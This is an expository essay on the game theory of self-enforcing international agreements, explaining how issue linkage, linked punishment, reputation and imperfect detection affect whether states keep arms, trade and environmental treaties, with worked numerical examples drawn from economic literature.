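# Issue linkage and reputation as enforcement in international agreements that lack verification

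## When an international agreement enforces itself

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Agreements between states mostly have to be self-enforcing, since no world government can compel the parties to comply. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018), a survey of the economic literature, explains that cooperation between countries can last if the short-run temptation to cheat is weaker than the threat of long-run punishment. Getting states to keep their promises can be harder than getting them to sign. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) notes that a country decides at the outset whether to join a treaty but decides every day whether to comply, and that a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their word until they notice.

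The delay matters most where nobody can reliably check what a state does. Without inspectors, a state may be tempted to cheat on an arms limit. But two governments that have signed one usually also trade, share airspace and borrow from the same banks. A breach that would benefit a state if only the arms limit were at stake may no longer do so if it puts these other dealings at risk. This raises the question of whether a state can keep several agreements together when it would break one, or even each, of them on its own. To answer it, we first need to know what makes a single agreement hold or fail.

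### One agreement on its own

Game theorists model the temptation to cheat as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by breaking a bargain whatever the other does, although both do better if both keep it than if both break it. For example, suppose two states agree to limit their arms, and each year's payoffs are measured against having no limit. If both comply, each gets 2. If only one breaches, it gets 12 and the other loses 11. If both breach, each gets 0. Each state therefore does better by breaching, whether its rival complies (12 rather than 2) or breaches (0 rather than −11). If they play the game only once, both breach and get 0, although both could have had 2.

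Repetition changes the calculation, because a state that breaches this year meets the same partner next year. Suppose both states follow a severe rule called the grim trigger: comply until someone breaches, and never comply again after that. Whether breach pays now depends on the following:

- **g**, the gain from breach: what a state gains in one period by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. For the arms limit this is 12 − 2 = 10.
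- **ℓ**, the stake: what the state loses in each later period if cooperation ends. Here it is 2 − 0 = 2.
- **δ**, the discount factor: the weight, between 0 and 1, that the state gives to the next period relative to the present one. It is low for a government that cares little about the future or doubts that its dealings with the partner will continue.

A loss of ℓ next year counts as δℓ today, the same loss a year later counts as δ²ℓ, and so on. The total, δℓ + δ²ℓ + δ³ℓ + …, is a geometric series whose sum is δℓ/(1−δ). So a state keeps the agreement if

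g ≤ δℓ/(1−δ).

With δ = 0.8, δ/(1−δ) equals 4, so the future counts four times the per-period stake. The arms limit then fails, since a state that breaches it gains 10 now and loses only 8 later. If the same two states have a trade agreement with a smaller temptation (g = 6) and a larger stake (ℓ = 4), a state that breaches it gains 6 and loses 16, so this agreement holds with 10 to spare. Rearranging the condition as δ ≥ g/(g+ℓ) gives the lowest discount factor at which each agreement holds.

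| Agreement | Gain from breach (g) | Stake per period (ℓ) | Future loss at δ = 0.8 | Holds alone at δ = 0.8? | Lowest δ at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms limit | 10 | 2 | 8 | No | 0.83 |
| Trade agreement | 6 | 4 | 16 | Yes | 0.60 |

Compliance is possible when the condition is met, but it is not guaranteed. If each state expects the other to breach, both will breach however patient they are. If the condition is not met, no rule of retaliation within the arms limit can sustain compliance. A state that ignores the limit can always secure at least the 0 it would have with no limit, so no punishment confined to that agreement can reduce its payoff by more than 2 a year.

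States can make an agreement easier to sustain by agreeing on less. In Harstad's climate models, when countries give the future too little weight for full cooperation, the best self-enforcing treaty may allow higher emissions than the ideal one, though still lower than with no treaty. A looser arms limit can also help, provided that loosening it shrinks the gain from breach faster than it shrinks the stake. For example, a limit with g = 5 and ℓ = 1.5 would survive at δ = 0.8, because the gain of 5 is less than the stake of 6, and each state would get 1.5 a year instead of 2. States can also reduce the gain from cheating directly. In Harstad's example, a country that has already invested in renewable energy gains less from burning fossil fuels in breach of its promise.

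The remaining possibility is to link the arms limit to another agreement. The future losses from breaking the trade agreement exceed the gains by 10, while those from breaking the arms limit fall short of the gains by only 2. If a breach of either ended both, a state would have to compare its total gains from breaking them with its total future losses.

### Seeing a breach and making it costly

These calculations all assume that the other state learns of a breach by the following year. It might learn through verification, which means agreed procedures for checking compliance, such as inspections, or through its own monitoring, which can involve anything from satellites to informers. Satellites may make an arms limit easy to monitor even without inspectors. Enforcement is whatever makes a violator worse off once others know of the breach, so an inspector's report does the violator no harm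 if nobody acts on it.

How much depends on speed of detection is plain from the model in Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. His two states play the same repeated dilemma in continuous time, and a cheat enjoys its gain for a detection lag Δ, the time the other side needs to notice and respond. If states could detect and answer a breach instantly, there would be no short-run gain and no enforcement problem. Fearon writes impatience as a discount rate r, where a higher r means less weight on the future. In the symbols used above, with g and ℓ now read as yearly flows, his condition for an enforceable agreement becomes

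e^(−rΔ) ≥ g/(g+ℓ).

The left-hand side is the discount factor over the length of the lag. A "period" in the simpler condition is the time that a breach goes unanswered, so slow detection weakens an agreement in the same way impatience does. If δ = 0.8 stands for one year, the arms limit would enforce itself if states could detect and answer breaches in a little under ten months instead of twelve. The trade agreement could tolerate a lag of about 27 months. An agreement that meets the condition by a wide margin can therefore survive poor monitoring, at least if every breach is eventually detected, as Fearon assumes.

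The condition has to hold for each state separately. The running example treats the two states as identical. In Fearon's model, they divide the benefits of cooperation, and the one with the smaller share has more to gain from breach and less to lose. Between equally powerful states, an even division is the easiest to enforce. A state that suffers badly without any agreement will keep to worse terms than one that can manage alone.

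### Striking a bargain and keeping it

States have to choose an agreement before they can keep one, and they usually disagree about which to choose. Fearon's main argument is about how choosing an agreement affects keeping it. In his model, two states can sign either of two agreements. Each state prefers a different one, and both lose by waiting, but each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. The state that gets its preferred agreement benefits from better terms in every later period, so a state that cares more about the future has more to gain by holding out. It also loses less by waiting, because an agreement next year is worth nearly as much to it as one today.

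A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but gives states reason to bargain harder over it and delay signing. In Fearon's model, when both possible agreements are enforceable and the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate r. In the trade agreement above, raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the future loss from a breach from 16 to 36 and slightly more than double the expected wait for a signature. Fearon contrasts arms and trade treaties that states expect to bind them for the foreseeable future with joint central bank interventions to steady a currency, where the gains soon run out and haggling makes little sense.

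In Fearon's model, states that expect no agreement to be enforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously. He infers that serious negotiations should occur mainly where monitoring and enforcement problems can probably be solved. A good record of compliance with existing treaties may therefore result as much from states' choice of which treaties to sign as from the force of any punishment.

Issue linkage, the joining of separate issues, can serve either step, and the literature uses the term for both. To strike a bargain, states trade concessions across issues. A government that cares most about fishing rights gives ground on tariffs to one with the opposite priorities, and both gain, although neither would have conceded anything on one issue alone. Tollison and Willett (1979) used the economics of exchange to make this case for linkage in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue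 linkages in international negotiations*. They observed that most of the well-publicised proposals of their time had the less friendly motive of extending a country's bargaining power from an area where it was strong into others.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding or subtracting issues can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of agreements that every party prefers to none, but can also reduce or destroy it. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, reached a similar result for a formal rule that any agreement must cover several issues at once. In their model of trade and pollution, such a rule sometimes stabilizes a global agreement. But when environmental compliance is expensive and countries can gain little by free-riding on a partial environmental agreement, the rule can make it worthwhile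 for a single country to stay out of cooperation on both issues.

In Opinio Juris' *Opening Comments on How International Law Works* (2008), a blog post introducing his book, the international law scholar Andrew Guzman describes two accounts of how developing countries came to accept TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. In the friendly account, the United States and its allies, after years of failure, won them over with market access and a promise to stop unilateral measures. In the unfriendly one, the United States threatened to shut them out of the trading system. In both accounts, linking the agreement to trade got it signed.

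Linked punishment here means a rule under which breach of one agreement ends or reduces cooperation under others. The economist Giovanni Maggi, whose classification Conconi adopts, calls this enforcement linkage. For example, the European Union can withdraw tariff preferences from a developing country that violates the international conventions on forced labour. Maggi distinguishes enforcement linkage from negotiation linkage, in which states trade concessions, and from participation linkage, in which the threat of sanctions in one area induces a state to join an agreement in another. States can sign two issues as a package without any rule for linked punishment, and they can also punish across issues that they negotiated years apart.

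### What a breach costs, and who imposes the cost

Guzman's theory of why states comply rests on what he calls the "Three Rs of Compliance". Reciprocity means that a violator loses the other side's compliance, as when one state breaks an arms limit and its rival stops observing it too. Retaliation is punishment that others inflict on the violator, such as a tariff imposed in response to a prohibited missile. Reputation is a state's standing as a trustworthy partner, which Thompson, in a discussion of Guzman's book, says a state needs to find cooperative partners in the future.

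The single-agreement condition counts only reciprocity. For the arms limit, reciprocity is worth 2 a year, which is too little, so retaliation or reputation would have to supply the rest. Guzman gives most of his attention to reputation because reputational sanctions avoid two problems that affect the others. Retaliation usually hurts the state that carries it out, so a violator may doubt that it will come. And when many states share the harm, as with climate change, each would rather leave the punishing to someone else. A government that declines to sign the next treaty with a partner it no longer trusts is acting in its own interest. This argument is sound, but it only explains why reputational sanctions are easy to impose. Their size depends on how much other states actually change their view of the violator.

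Linked punishment and reputation are easy to confuse because both can cause a state that breaches the arms limit to lose trade. With linked punishment, one state threatens to end the trade agreement if the other breaks the arms limit. This threat can deter even if a breach would reveal nothing new about the violator, but it fails if the potential violator doubts that its partner would give up its own gains from trade. With reputation, other governments see the breach, draw conclusions about the state that committed it, and treat it differently afterwards without having announced any rule. Enforcement is weaker if they conclude too little, for instance that the state cheats on arms but pays its debts, because the damage then stays in one field.

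A breach can trigger punishment through a linked agreement without damaging the violator's reputation, or the reverse. Suppose a new government breaks the arms limit in a panic, and everyone accepts that it would not do so again. Its partner may still cancel the trade agreement, because the rule requires it and an exception would weaken the next threat, but the violator's reputation with other states hardly suffers. Suppose instead that a third country, outside both agreements, learns that the violator planned the breach while still negotiating. It has no punishment to carry out, but it now has a reason to ask the violator for payment in advance.

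## Linking the punishment for breach across agreements

The two states in the running example could try to save the arms limit by linking the punishments, so that if either state breaks the arms limit or the trade agreement, both agreements end for good. Assume for now that each state sees every breach by the following year and would carry out the punishment. Both assumptions make the rule more likely to work.

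Governments sometimes punish across issues. Limão (2002) mentions in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* that the World Trade Organization authorized Ecuador to ignore its intellectual-property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the Union's trade policy on bananas.

### Why a state would break everything at once

If a state broke only the arms limit, it would gain 10 and lose both agreements. That loss is 2 + 4 = 6 a year, or 24 in total at δ = 0.8, so the breach would leave it worse off. But a state that breaks the arms limit will lose the trade agreement next year whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep the trade agreement this year. If it breaks both together, it gains 10 + 6 = 16 and still loses 24. To deter a breach, the threatened loss therefore has to exceed 16 rather than 10.

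The same reasoning applies to any number of agreements. Once a single breach ends them all, the punishment for one breach is the same as for ten, and each further breach adds to the gain. A state therefore keeps the bundle if what it would gain by breaking everything does not exceed what it would lose when everything ends:

Σg ≤ δΣℓ/(1−δ).

This is the pooled condition, and Limão's condition for linked trade and environmental policy has the same form. In the running example, 16 ≤ 24, so the states can keep both the arms limit and the trade agreement.

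| | Gain from breach | Future loss at δ = 0.8 | Loss minus gain | Lowest δ at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms limit alone | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0.83 |
| Trade agreement alone | 6 | 16 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Both, with linked punishment | 16 | 24 | 8 | 0.73 |

The arms limit uses only 2 of the 10 that the trade agreement has to spare, so the same trade agreement could support at most five arms limits of this kind.

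Linking can also bring down an agreement that would have survived on its own. At δ = 0.7 the trade agreement holds alone, since a state that breaks it gains 6 and loses 9.3. Linked to the arms limit, it fails, because a state that breaks both gains 16 and loses 14. Under a rigid linking rule, the states would then lose their trade agreement as well as their arms limit. They can avoid this by choosing more carefully what to link, for example by linking trade to the looser arms limit described earlier, with g = 5 and ℓ = 1.5. That limit would fail alone at δ = 0.7 (a gain of 5 against a loss of 3.5), but it holds when linked to the trade agreement (11 against 12.8). Limão proves, for two identical countries, that governments that can set the terms of their agreements never do worse with linked punishment than without it, because they can still choose any terms that separate punishment would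 have sustained.

### Agreements that would all fail alone

The trade agreement rescues the arms limit because it has something to spare. Two agreements with nothing to spare cannot rescue each other, at least if their payoffs simply add up, so that what a state gains or loses under one agreement does not depend on what happens under the other. The proof is short. If a state would break each agreement alone, then

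g₁ > δℓ₁/(1−δ) and g₂ > δℓ₂/(1−δ).

Adding the two inequalities gives

g₁ + g₂ > δ(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/(1−δ),

which is the pooled condition with the sign reversed. The state would break the bundle too. Adding more agreements of the same kind does not help: a state with ten copies of the arms limit would gain 100 by breaking them all and lose 80.

Economists first worked out this result for companies. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked whether firms that compete in several markets find it easier to keep prices high in all of them. Such firms are much like states, since no court will enforce their agreement to fix prices. The paper shows that meeting in more markets does not always help. It makes no difference if the firms are identical, the markets are identical and unit costs do not change with output. Many economists had suspected that it helps, because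 a firm that cuts its price in one market risks a price war in all of them.

*Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* (Spagnolo 1999) reproduces their proof, in which two firms share a market equally at a high price. If one firm slightly undercuts the other, it takes the whole market for one period and gains the other's half of the profit. A price war follows, and the firm loses its own half in every later period. Because the one-period gain equals the loss in each later period, the firms can keep the high price only if δ is at least 1/2. Adding a second such market doubles both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays at 1/2. Dividing the markets unevenly does not help either, because a larger share for one firm leaves the other with a smaller share and more to gain from undercutting.

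Contact does help when the markets differ. Suppose the firms can change their prices every year in one market but only every two years in another, and that each market would yield the same yearly gain from cheating and the same yearly stake, both equal to 1. In the market with yearly prices the threshold is 0.5. In the slower market a cheat enjoys its gain for two years before its rival can respond. It gains 1 + δ and loses δ²/(1−δ), so the firms need δ² ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least 0.707. If the firms punish a cheat in both markets as soon as they can change each price, the condition becomes

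2 + δ ≤ (δ + δ²)/(1−δ),

which simplifies to δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least 0.618. Firms with δ = 0.65 could keep prices high in both markets with linked punishment, but only in the faster one without it. Neubauer (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Collusion and the Internal Structure of Firms*, describes this as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to the other. Two treaties would differ in the same way if a state could respond to a breach within months under one but only after years under the other.

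### Two states with opposite temptations

The proof that linking failing agreements cannot make them hold applies to one state at a time. An agreement fails if either party would break it, and the party that would break one agreement may be willing to keep the other. Suppose two states share a river and a fishing ground. The upstream state would gain 10 by breaking a pollution agreement and lose only 1 a year if it ended, because most of its waste flows downstream. It would gain 2 by breaking a fishing agreement and lose 5 a year without it. For the downstream state, the figures for the two agreements are swapped.

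At a discount factor of δ = 0.8, neither agreement survives alone. The upstream state would gain 10 by breaking the pollution agreement and lose only 4, and the downstream state would break the fishing agreement. With linked punishment, each state would gain 12 by breaking both agreements and lose 24, so both hold. Linking works here even though the payoffs from one agreement don't depend on the other, because each state would lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement that the other is tempted to break.

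Much of the work on states starts from cases of this sort. The political scientist Michael McGinnis studied linkage in repeated games between states in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (1986). Environmental economists took up the idea in the 1990s. Folmer and two co-authors argued in *Interconnected games and international environmental problems* (1993) that countries could benefit by linking dilemmas whose payoffs favour different sides. Cesar and de Zeeuw later modelled two countries that face a prisoner's dilemma on each of two unrelated issues. Limão reports that they found that if the countries value different issues, neither issue supports any cooperation alone, but linking them allows cooperation on both.

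Just and Netanyahu (2000), in *The importance of structure in linking games*, concluded that linking helps in such cases less often than these authors had claimed. They compared what two countries can obtain when each agreement has to leave both of them better off with what they can obtain when only the package has to. Linking two prisoner's dilemmas often added possible outcomes. But where full cooperation on both issues was the best result for the two countries together, they could already reach it without the link. The added outcomes involved partial or intermittent cooperation, and were attractive only if the countries cared about how evenly they shared the gains. Linking two chicken games, in which each side would rather give way than have both refuse, added no possible outcomes.

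These results do not rule out the bargain over the river and the fishing ground. Just and Netanyahu compared payoffs without a discount factor, so they did not consider countries that both want full cooperation but are too impatient to keep to it. Their model fits cases where one side expects to gain little from an agreement. Their example is water negotiations between Israelis and Palestinians, where they argue that the potential gains heavily favour the Israelis. Linking water to an issue that heavily favours the Palestinians would be useful. Neither side would then want to abandon the package, because each would lose more on the issue that favours it than it could gain on the other.

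### When the deeper agreement pays for the weaker one

In the running example, the arms limit uses enforcement that the trade agreement did not need. Governments may have none to spare if they have already made the trade agreement as ambitious as they can sustain. Limão studies this problem in a model of two identical countries, each of which sets a tariff on imports and a tax on a polluting industry. Without agreements, tariffs are too high because part of their cost falls on foreign exporters. If pollution crosses the border, the taxes are also too low because part of the damage falls abroad. Ideally, both countries would set tariffs at zero and set pollution taxes that reflect the damage on both sides of the border, but in the model they are too impatient to sustain both policies.

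Limão first assumes that the two policies are independent, meaning that the level of one does not affect the benefit of changing the other. Under this assumption, if tariff cuts are easier to enforce than pollution taxes, linked punishment leads to higher pollution taxes and higher tariffs. When tariffs are near zero, and so close to the best possible level, a small increase does the countries almost no harm but reduces their temptation to cheat on trade. More of the threatened punishment can then deter cheating on pollution taxes. This lets the countries raise those taxes, which are still well below the best level, and they gain more from doing so than they lose from the higher tariff.

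Tariffs may be the easier issue, because a country that refuses to cut its own can be left out of other countries' tariff cuts, whereas it benefits from their cuts in greenhouse gases even if it makes none itself. Opponents of linkage in trade negotiations worry that trade will suffer for the sake of other goals, and Limão regards this result as a formal justification for their concern. The tariffs and the pollution taxes both raise prices for consumers of imported goods, so an agreement that benefits each country as a whole may still be hard to get through a legislature.

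An arms limit linked to trade could have the same effect. If the trade agreement has 10 of spare enforcement, adding the arms limit does not reduce trade. But if the two governments have already used that spare enforcement to make deeper tariff cuts, they will have to give up some of those cuts to sustain the arms limit.

### Breaking only one agreement at a time

The pooled condition assumes that a state can break every agreement in the same period, which may be too pessimistic. A chance to cheat on a fishing quota might come in a good season, and a chance to cheat on an arms limit only after a technical breakthrough. If a state can break only one agreement in any period and its partner responds before the next chance arises, the state weighs the gain from one breach against the loss of the benefits from all the agreements.

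If two identical arms limits each have g = 10 and ℓ = 2, then at δ = 0.8 a state that can break only one at a time gains 10 and loses 16 under linked punishment. Linking therefore sustains both limits, though each would fail alone. If the state can break both at once, it gains 20 and loses 16, so the limit on pooling applies again.

Conlon (2005), in *Seemingly Unrelated Repeated Games*, found a less obvious version of this effect. In his example, player A meets either B or C at random each period, and the pair can cooperate at a medium or high level. High cooperation gives higher payoffs but is more tempting to break. If B and C each punish A only for cheating them, A is patient enough for high cooperation only if its discount rate is below 6.25 percent. If each also stops cooperating after A cheats the other, A can sustain high cooperation at any rate below 12.5 percent.

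Conlon then assumed that B and C do not want to punish A for what it did to someone else. Even so, A can sustain high cooperation at rates up to about 9.4 percent. If A cheats B, it loses that relationship and has less reason to behave well towards C, so C can rely on A for medium cooperation at most. A therefore loses some cooperation with C, although C never meant to punish it. Conlon calls this bootstrapping and finds it fragile. It disappears if A can cheat both partners at once, and adding a third partner can reverse it and destroy cooperation altogether. He also doubts that people would easily discover such a strategy by intuition.

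The pooled condition is the safer test for states, because a state that knows its partner will end every agreement after one breach has a reason to wait until it can break several together. It might prepare secretly for years and then abandon them all in the same month.

### When one issue changes the value of another

So far the gains and losses from different agreements have simply been added together, but they may interact. A government may be able to do without one of two gas suppliers but not without both, so losing the second hurts more than losing the first. Linked punishment can then sustain two agreements that the same state would otherwise break, which it cannot do when payoffs are additive.

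Suppose two agreements each have g = 10 and ℓ = 2 as long as the other stays in force, and δ = 0.8. With separate punishment, a state gains 10 and loses 8 by breaking either one, so it does not keep both. Suppose also that the state gains 16 instead of 20 by breaking both, and loses 5 a year instead of 4 when both end. With linked punishment, it would gain 16 and lose 20 by breaking both, so it keeps both agreements.

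| | Gain from breach | Loss per period | Future loss at δ = 0.8 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break one agreement, lose only that one | 10 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Break both, if payoffs simply added | 20 | 4 | 16 | No |
| Break both, with the interaction | 16 | 5 | 20 | Yes |

The improvement comes from two sources. The second breach adds only 6 to the gain because the state has already obtained most of what it wanted from the first. The second loss adds 3 a year instead of 2 because the state can no longer fall back on the other agreement. In this example, either change alone would make the gains equal the losses. More generally, the interaction has to be worth at least as much as the combined shortfall of the two agreements, which here is 4.

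Spagnolo calls payoffs like these substitutes, because doing well on one issue makes the other matter less. He began with firms whose managers prefer steady profits to a large profit one year and none the next. Such managers have a strictly concave objective, which means that each extra unit of profit in a given year is worth less to them than the last. Their bonuses might be capped, for example, or they might fear that one bad year will get them fired. Spagnolo proved that when firms have strictly concave objectives, meeting in several markets always makes collusion easier to sustain, even if the firms and markets are identical. A firm that cheats in every market receives all its extra profits in the same year, so each additional unit is worth less to it. The punishment then reduces its profits in every market at once, when each remaining unit is worth more.

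One of his examples values a year's total profit π at ln(1 + π). Suppose each market yields a total profit of 2, so that a colluding firm earns 1 in each. The threshold for two markets is then as follows:

- **With linked punishment**, cheating in both markets raises the firm's payoff from ln 3 to ln 5 for one year, and then reduces it to zero. The firms can collude if δ is at least 0.32.
- **With separate punishment**, cheating in one market raises the payoff from ln 3 to ln 4, and afterwards the firm still earns ln 2 from the other. Collusion in both markets needs a δ of at least 0.42.
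- **If the firms collude in only one market** and earn nothing in the other, they need a δ of at least 0.37.

At δ = 0.35, the firms cannot sustain collusion in either market unless they link punishment, which lets them sustain it in both. The proof about failing agreements does not apply because it assumed that payoffs add.

A government could also have preferences like these. A minister who expects to lose office after one very bad year may fear losing trade, credit and military security at once more than the sum of separate estimates would suggest. But a government about to lose office might also care very little about next year. Its low δ would then weaken every agreement in the bundle, which could outweigh any benefit from the interaction.

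### Complements and separate agencies

Payoffs can also interact in the opposite direction, as complements, if doing well on one issue makes the other more valuable. A party that breaks both agreements may then gain more than the sum of what it would gain by breaking each one alone. It may also lose less when both agreements end than the sum of what it would lose if each ended alone.

Suppose that breaking either of two agreements while the other is in force gives a state a one-time gain of g = 7 and an annual loss of ℓ = 2 afterwards. At a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the state would gain 7 and lose 8, so it would not break just one. If it would gain 16 from breaking both and then lose 3.5 a year, its total loss would be only 14, so it would break both. Punishing each breach separately would not prevent this, because the state could still break both agreements in the same year and would lose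 both, as it would under linked punishment.

In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo applies his argument to governments and considers a different remedy. When issues are complements, a government may do better to delegate them to independent national agencies. In the example, if a separate agency controlled each issue, cared only about that issue, and took the other agreement as given, each agency would compare a gain of 7 with a loss of 8 and comply, and nobody could plan the double breach. The agencies have to be truly independent, because if the head of government can overrule them both, the temptation to break both agreements returns.

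Delegation has the opposite effect when linkage is useful. The arms limit in the running example survives because one government weighs the loss of trade against the gain from new weapons. A defence ministry that ignored trade would break the limit. Neubauer makes the same point about companies. If each division decides for its own market, a threat to retaliate in all markets is no longer credible, and the firm cannot use spare enforcement power from one market in another.

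Neubauer also shows how costs can determine which arrangement works better. In her model two firms sell in two markets, and producing more for one market changes the cost of producing for the other. If serving both markets raises costs, for example because they compete for the same capacity, collusion is easier when headquarters decides for both. If serving both lowers costs, collusion is easier when the divisions decide separately, as long as the savings are not too large. Similarly, a state with two secret weapons programmes could gain less from a double breach if they compete for the same few engineers, and more if they save money by sharing one hidden laboratory.

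### Trade and pollution

Limão gives the most detailed account of how such interactions might arise between real policies. In Spagnolo's models, each issue has its own payoff, and the interaction comes from how the player values the total. Limão points out that payoffs cannot be separated this way for many of the issues governments want to link. A tariff on cars and a pollution tax on car makers both change the price of cars and how many each country produces, so no part of the government's payoff depends on only one of them.

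Limão shows that linking allows more cooperation on both issues if the gain from breaking both agreements is no greater than the sum of the separate gains, the loss when both end is no smaller than the sum of the separate losses, and at least one of these inequalities is strict. These are the two interactions in the worked case above. He says that linkage then creates enforcement, whereas it only reallocates enforcement when the policies are independent.

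Limão's result agrees with Spagnolo's, though the terminology can be confusing. Limão finds that linkage creates enforcement when the levels of two policies, tariffs and pollution taxes, are complements, while Spagnolo finds that it does so when the payoffs from two issues are substitutes. Countries cooperate by lowering their tariffs and raising their pollution taxes. If a higher tariff makes a pollution tax more useful, a lower tariff makes it less useful, so cooperation on one issue reduces the value of further cooperation on the other.

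A country that breaks its promise on tariffs shelters its own industry, which then produces and pollutes more. If each additional unit of pollution does more harm than the last, the country gains less by also cutting its pollution tax, which reduces the gain from breaking both promises. When the partner punishes the breach by raising its own tariffs, its industry expands too, and some of the extra pollution crosses the border. If the partner also cuts its pollution tax, the two punishments together harm the country by more than the sum of their separate effects.

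The mechanism depends on three conditions. Some of the pollution must cross the border, since otherwise the partner's factories do no environmental harm to the country being punished. The government must also care enough about the damage for it to outweigh an opposing effect through export prices. A pollution tax abroad increases a country's own exports, but those exports are worth less when foreign tariffs have lowered their price. Limão infers that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries that give little weight to pollution. Finally, industries that compete with imports must not have too much political influence, because a government that mainly wants to protect their profits has more to lose from a pollution tax when tariffs have caused them to expand.

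Linking punishment may achieve nothing even when the policies are closely related. Limão describes a 1998 model by Ederington in which governments can use a tariff or a production tax to turn the prices of traded goods in their favour. Linking the two policies achieved no more than separate punishment, because the tariff was the most effective instrument for this. In a later model, Ederington added a cross-border externality and asked how patient countries must be to sustain the ideal policies. Linking made no difference when countries could use only policies in their import industries, but separate punishment required more patience than linked punishment when they could use only policies in their export industries.

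### Which issues might be substitutes

Testing whether two agreements are substitutes in the useful sense requires comparing six amounts: the gain from breaking each agreement while keeping the other, the gain from breaking both, and the three corresponding losses. Two issues can seem related without their agreements being substitutes in this sense. Limão contrasts a related pair, tariffs and pollution standards for cars, with an unrelated pair, car tariffs and whaling rules, for which adding the separate payoffs is a reasonable approximation.

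Loans from two foreign lenders are a plausible example of substitutes. Defaulting on one loan meets the most urgent need of a government that is short of cash, so a second default in the same year is worth less to it. The government can probably manage without one lender if the other keeps lending, but not without both. The gains and the losses therefore both favour linked punishment. Agreements on two sources of an essential good, such as gas from one neighbour and electricity from another, satisfy the condition on losses for the same reason. Whether they satisfy the condition on gains depends on what a breach would bring in. A state that wants to divert fuel for its own use may get all it needs from one breach.

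Arms limits are harder to classify. Suppose two treaties limit two kinds of missile that can hit the same targets. A state that secretly builds one kind gains little more by building the other, so its gain from breaking both treaties is less than the sum of the separate gains. But once its rival is free to build one kind, the remaining treaty offers little protection, so the state's loss when both treaties end is also less than the sum of the separate losses. If the state gains 12 by breaking both and loses 2.5 a year once both end, then at δ = 0.8 its discounted loss is 10, and the bundle of treaties fails even though the missiles are substitutes.

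Linking an arms limit to a trade agreement could strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how the two interact. After an arms race begins, a state may need trade revenue more urgently, so losing both agreements would hurt it more. But a state that is secretly paying for new weapons might also find the extra revenue from breaking its trade promises more useful, which would increase the gain from breaching both.

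Analysts can find evidence about losses in cases where one of a state's agreements lapses for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. If the state then offers more to renew the other, that suggests the remaining agreement has become more valuable to it. Gains from breach are harder to observe, since states rarely break two agreements at once and seldom reveal what they gained. For industrial policies, analysts could calculate the gains using a trade model with estimates of prices, output and pollution damage. For secret weapons programmes, they could ask whether the programmes would compete for the same staff, money and sites. Limão says that establishing whether a country meets his conditions requires "a case-by-case examination".

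## What linked punishment can do when breaches are hard to see

The pooled condition held in the running example because each state saw every breach by the following year. Without inspectors, neither state could count on this for an arms limit. Suppose that the partner notices a breach of the arms limit with probability q in any given year. A breach of the trade agreement remains obvious, since exporters complain as soon as they have to pay a higher tariff. As before, once a state notices a breach of either agreement, both end for good.

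### Missed breaches

A state can now commit a covert breach, building weapons in secret while visibly keeping its trade promises. Let L be the stake in the whole bundle, here 2 + 4 = 6. In each year of undetected cheating the state receives L plus the extra g, and with probability 1−q it can do the same again next year. If C is the value of cheating until the partner notices, then

C = L + g + δ(1−q)C, which gives C = (L+g)/(1−δ+δq).

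Compliance is worth L/(1−δ). Comparing the two values and rearranging, the state keeps the arms limit if

g ≤ δqL/(1−δ).

A state caught breaching one agreement now stands to lose the whole bundle, but it weighs that loss by the chance of detection, q. For the arms limit, with a gain from cheating of g = 10 and a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the bundle has to be worth at least 2.5/q a year to deter a breach.

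| Detection probability (q) | Average years before the partner notices | Stake needed (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.42 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 250 |
| 0 | Never notices | No stake is enough |

The running example therefore needs a q of about 0.42. At q = 0.1, the two states would have to link further agreements worth 19 a year to each of them, and each added agreement would bring its own temptation into the pooled condition. At q = 0, linkage achieves nothing. Linkage is thus hard to use against activities that fit inside ordinary laboratories, such as the biological weapons work that the Soviet Union continued after promising to stop.

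Secrecy also changes which breach is most tempting. When the partner is sure to see any breach, a state that breaks one agreement may as well break them all. At q = 0.1, a state that breaks only the arms limit gains 10 and expects to lose 2.4. If it also broke the trade agreement, it would gain 16, but its partner would be sure to notice and it would lose 24. A covert violator therefore has as much reason as an honest state to keep the trade agreement, so its partner can learn little about its weapons from its conduct in trade.

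Fearon's model has a fixed detection lag, so a state that cheats knows how long it is safe. A constant yearly chance of detection deters better than a fixed lag equal to the average time to detection. If a breach of the arms limit went unpunished for exactly ten years, the bundle would have to be worth 83 a year to deter it, compared with 25 if the partner had a 10 percent chance of noticing each year. The fixed lag deters less because the state collects most of its discounted gain before it loses anything, while under a yearly chance of detection it could lose the bundle the next year. Governments that rely on their own intelligence services therefore have a reason to keep rivals uncertain about what they can detect.

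### False alarms

Monitoring can also produce signs of a breach that never happened. A satellite may photograph a fertilizer plant that looks like a weapons factory, or an informer may invent a laboratory to get paid. Let f be the probability of an alarm in a year when the state has complied, and let q now be the probability of an alarm when it has not. If any alarm ends all cooperation, compliance is worth

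V = L + δ(1−f)V, which gives V = L/(1−δ+δf).

A breach this year raises the chance of losing V from f to q, so the state complies if

g ≤ δ(q−f)L/(1−δ+δf).

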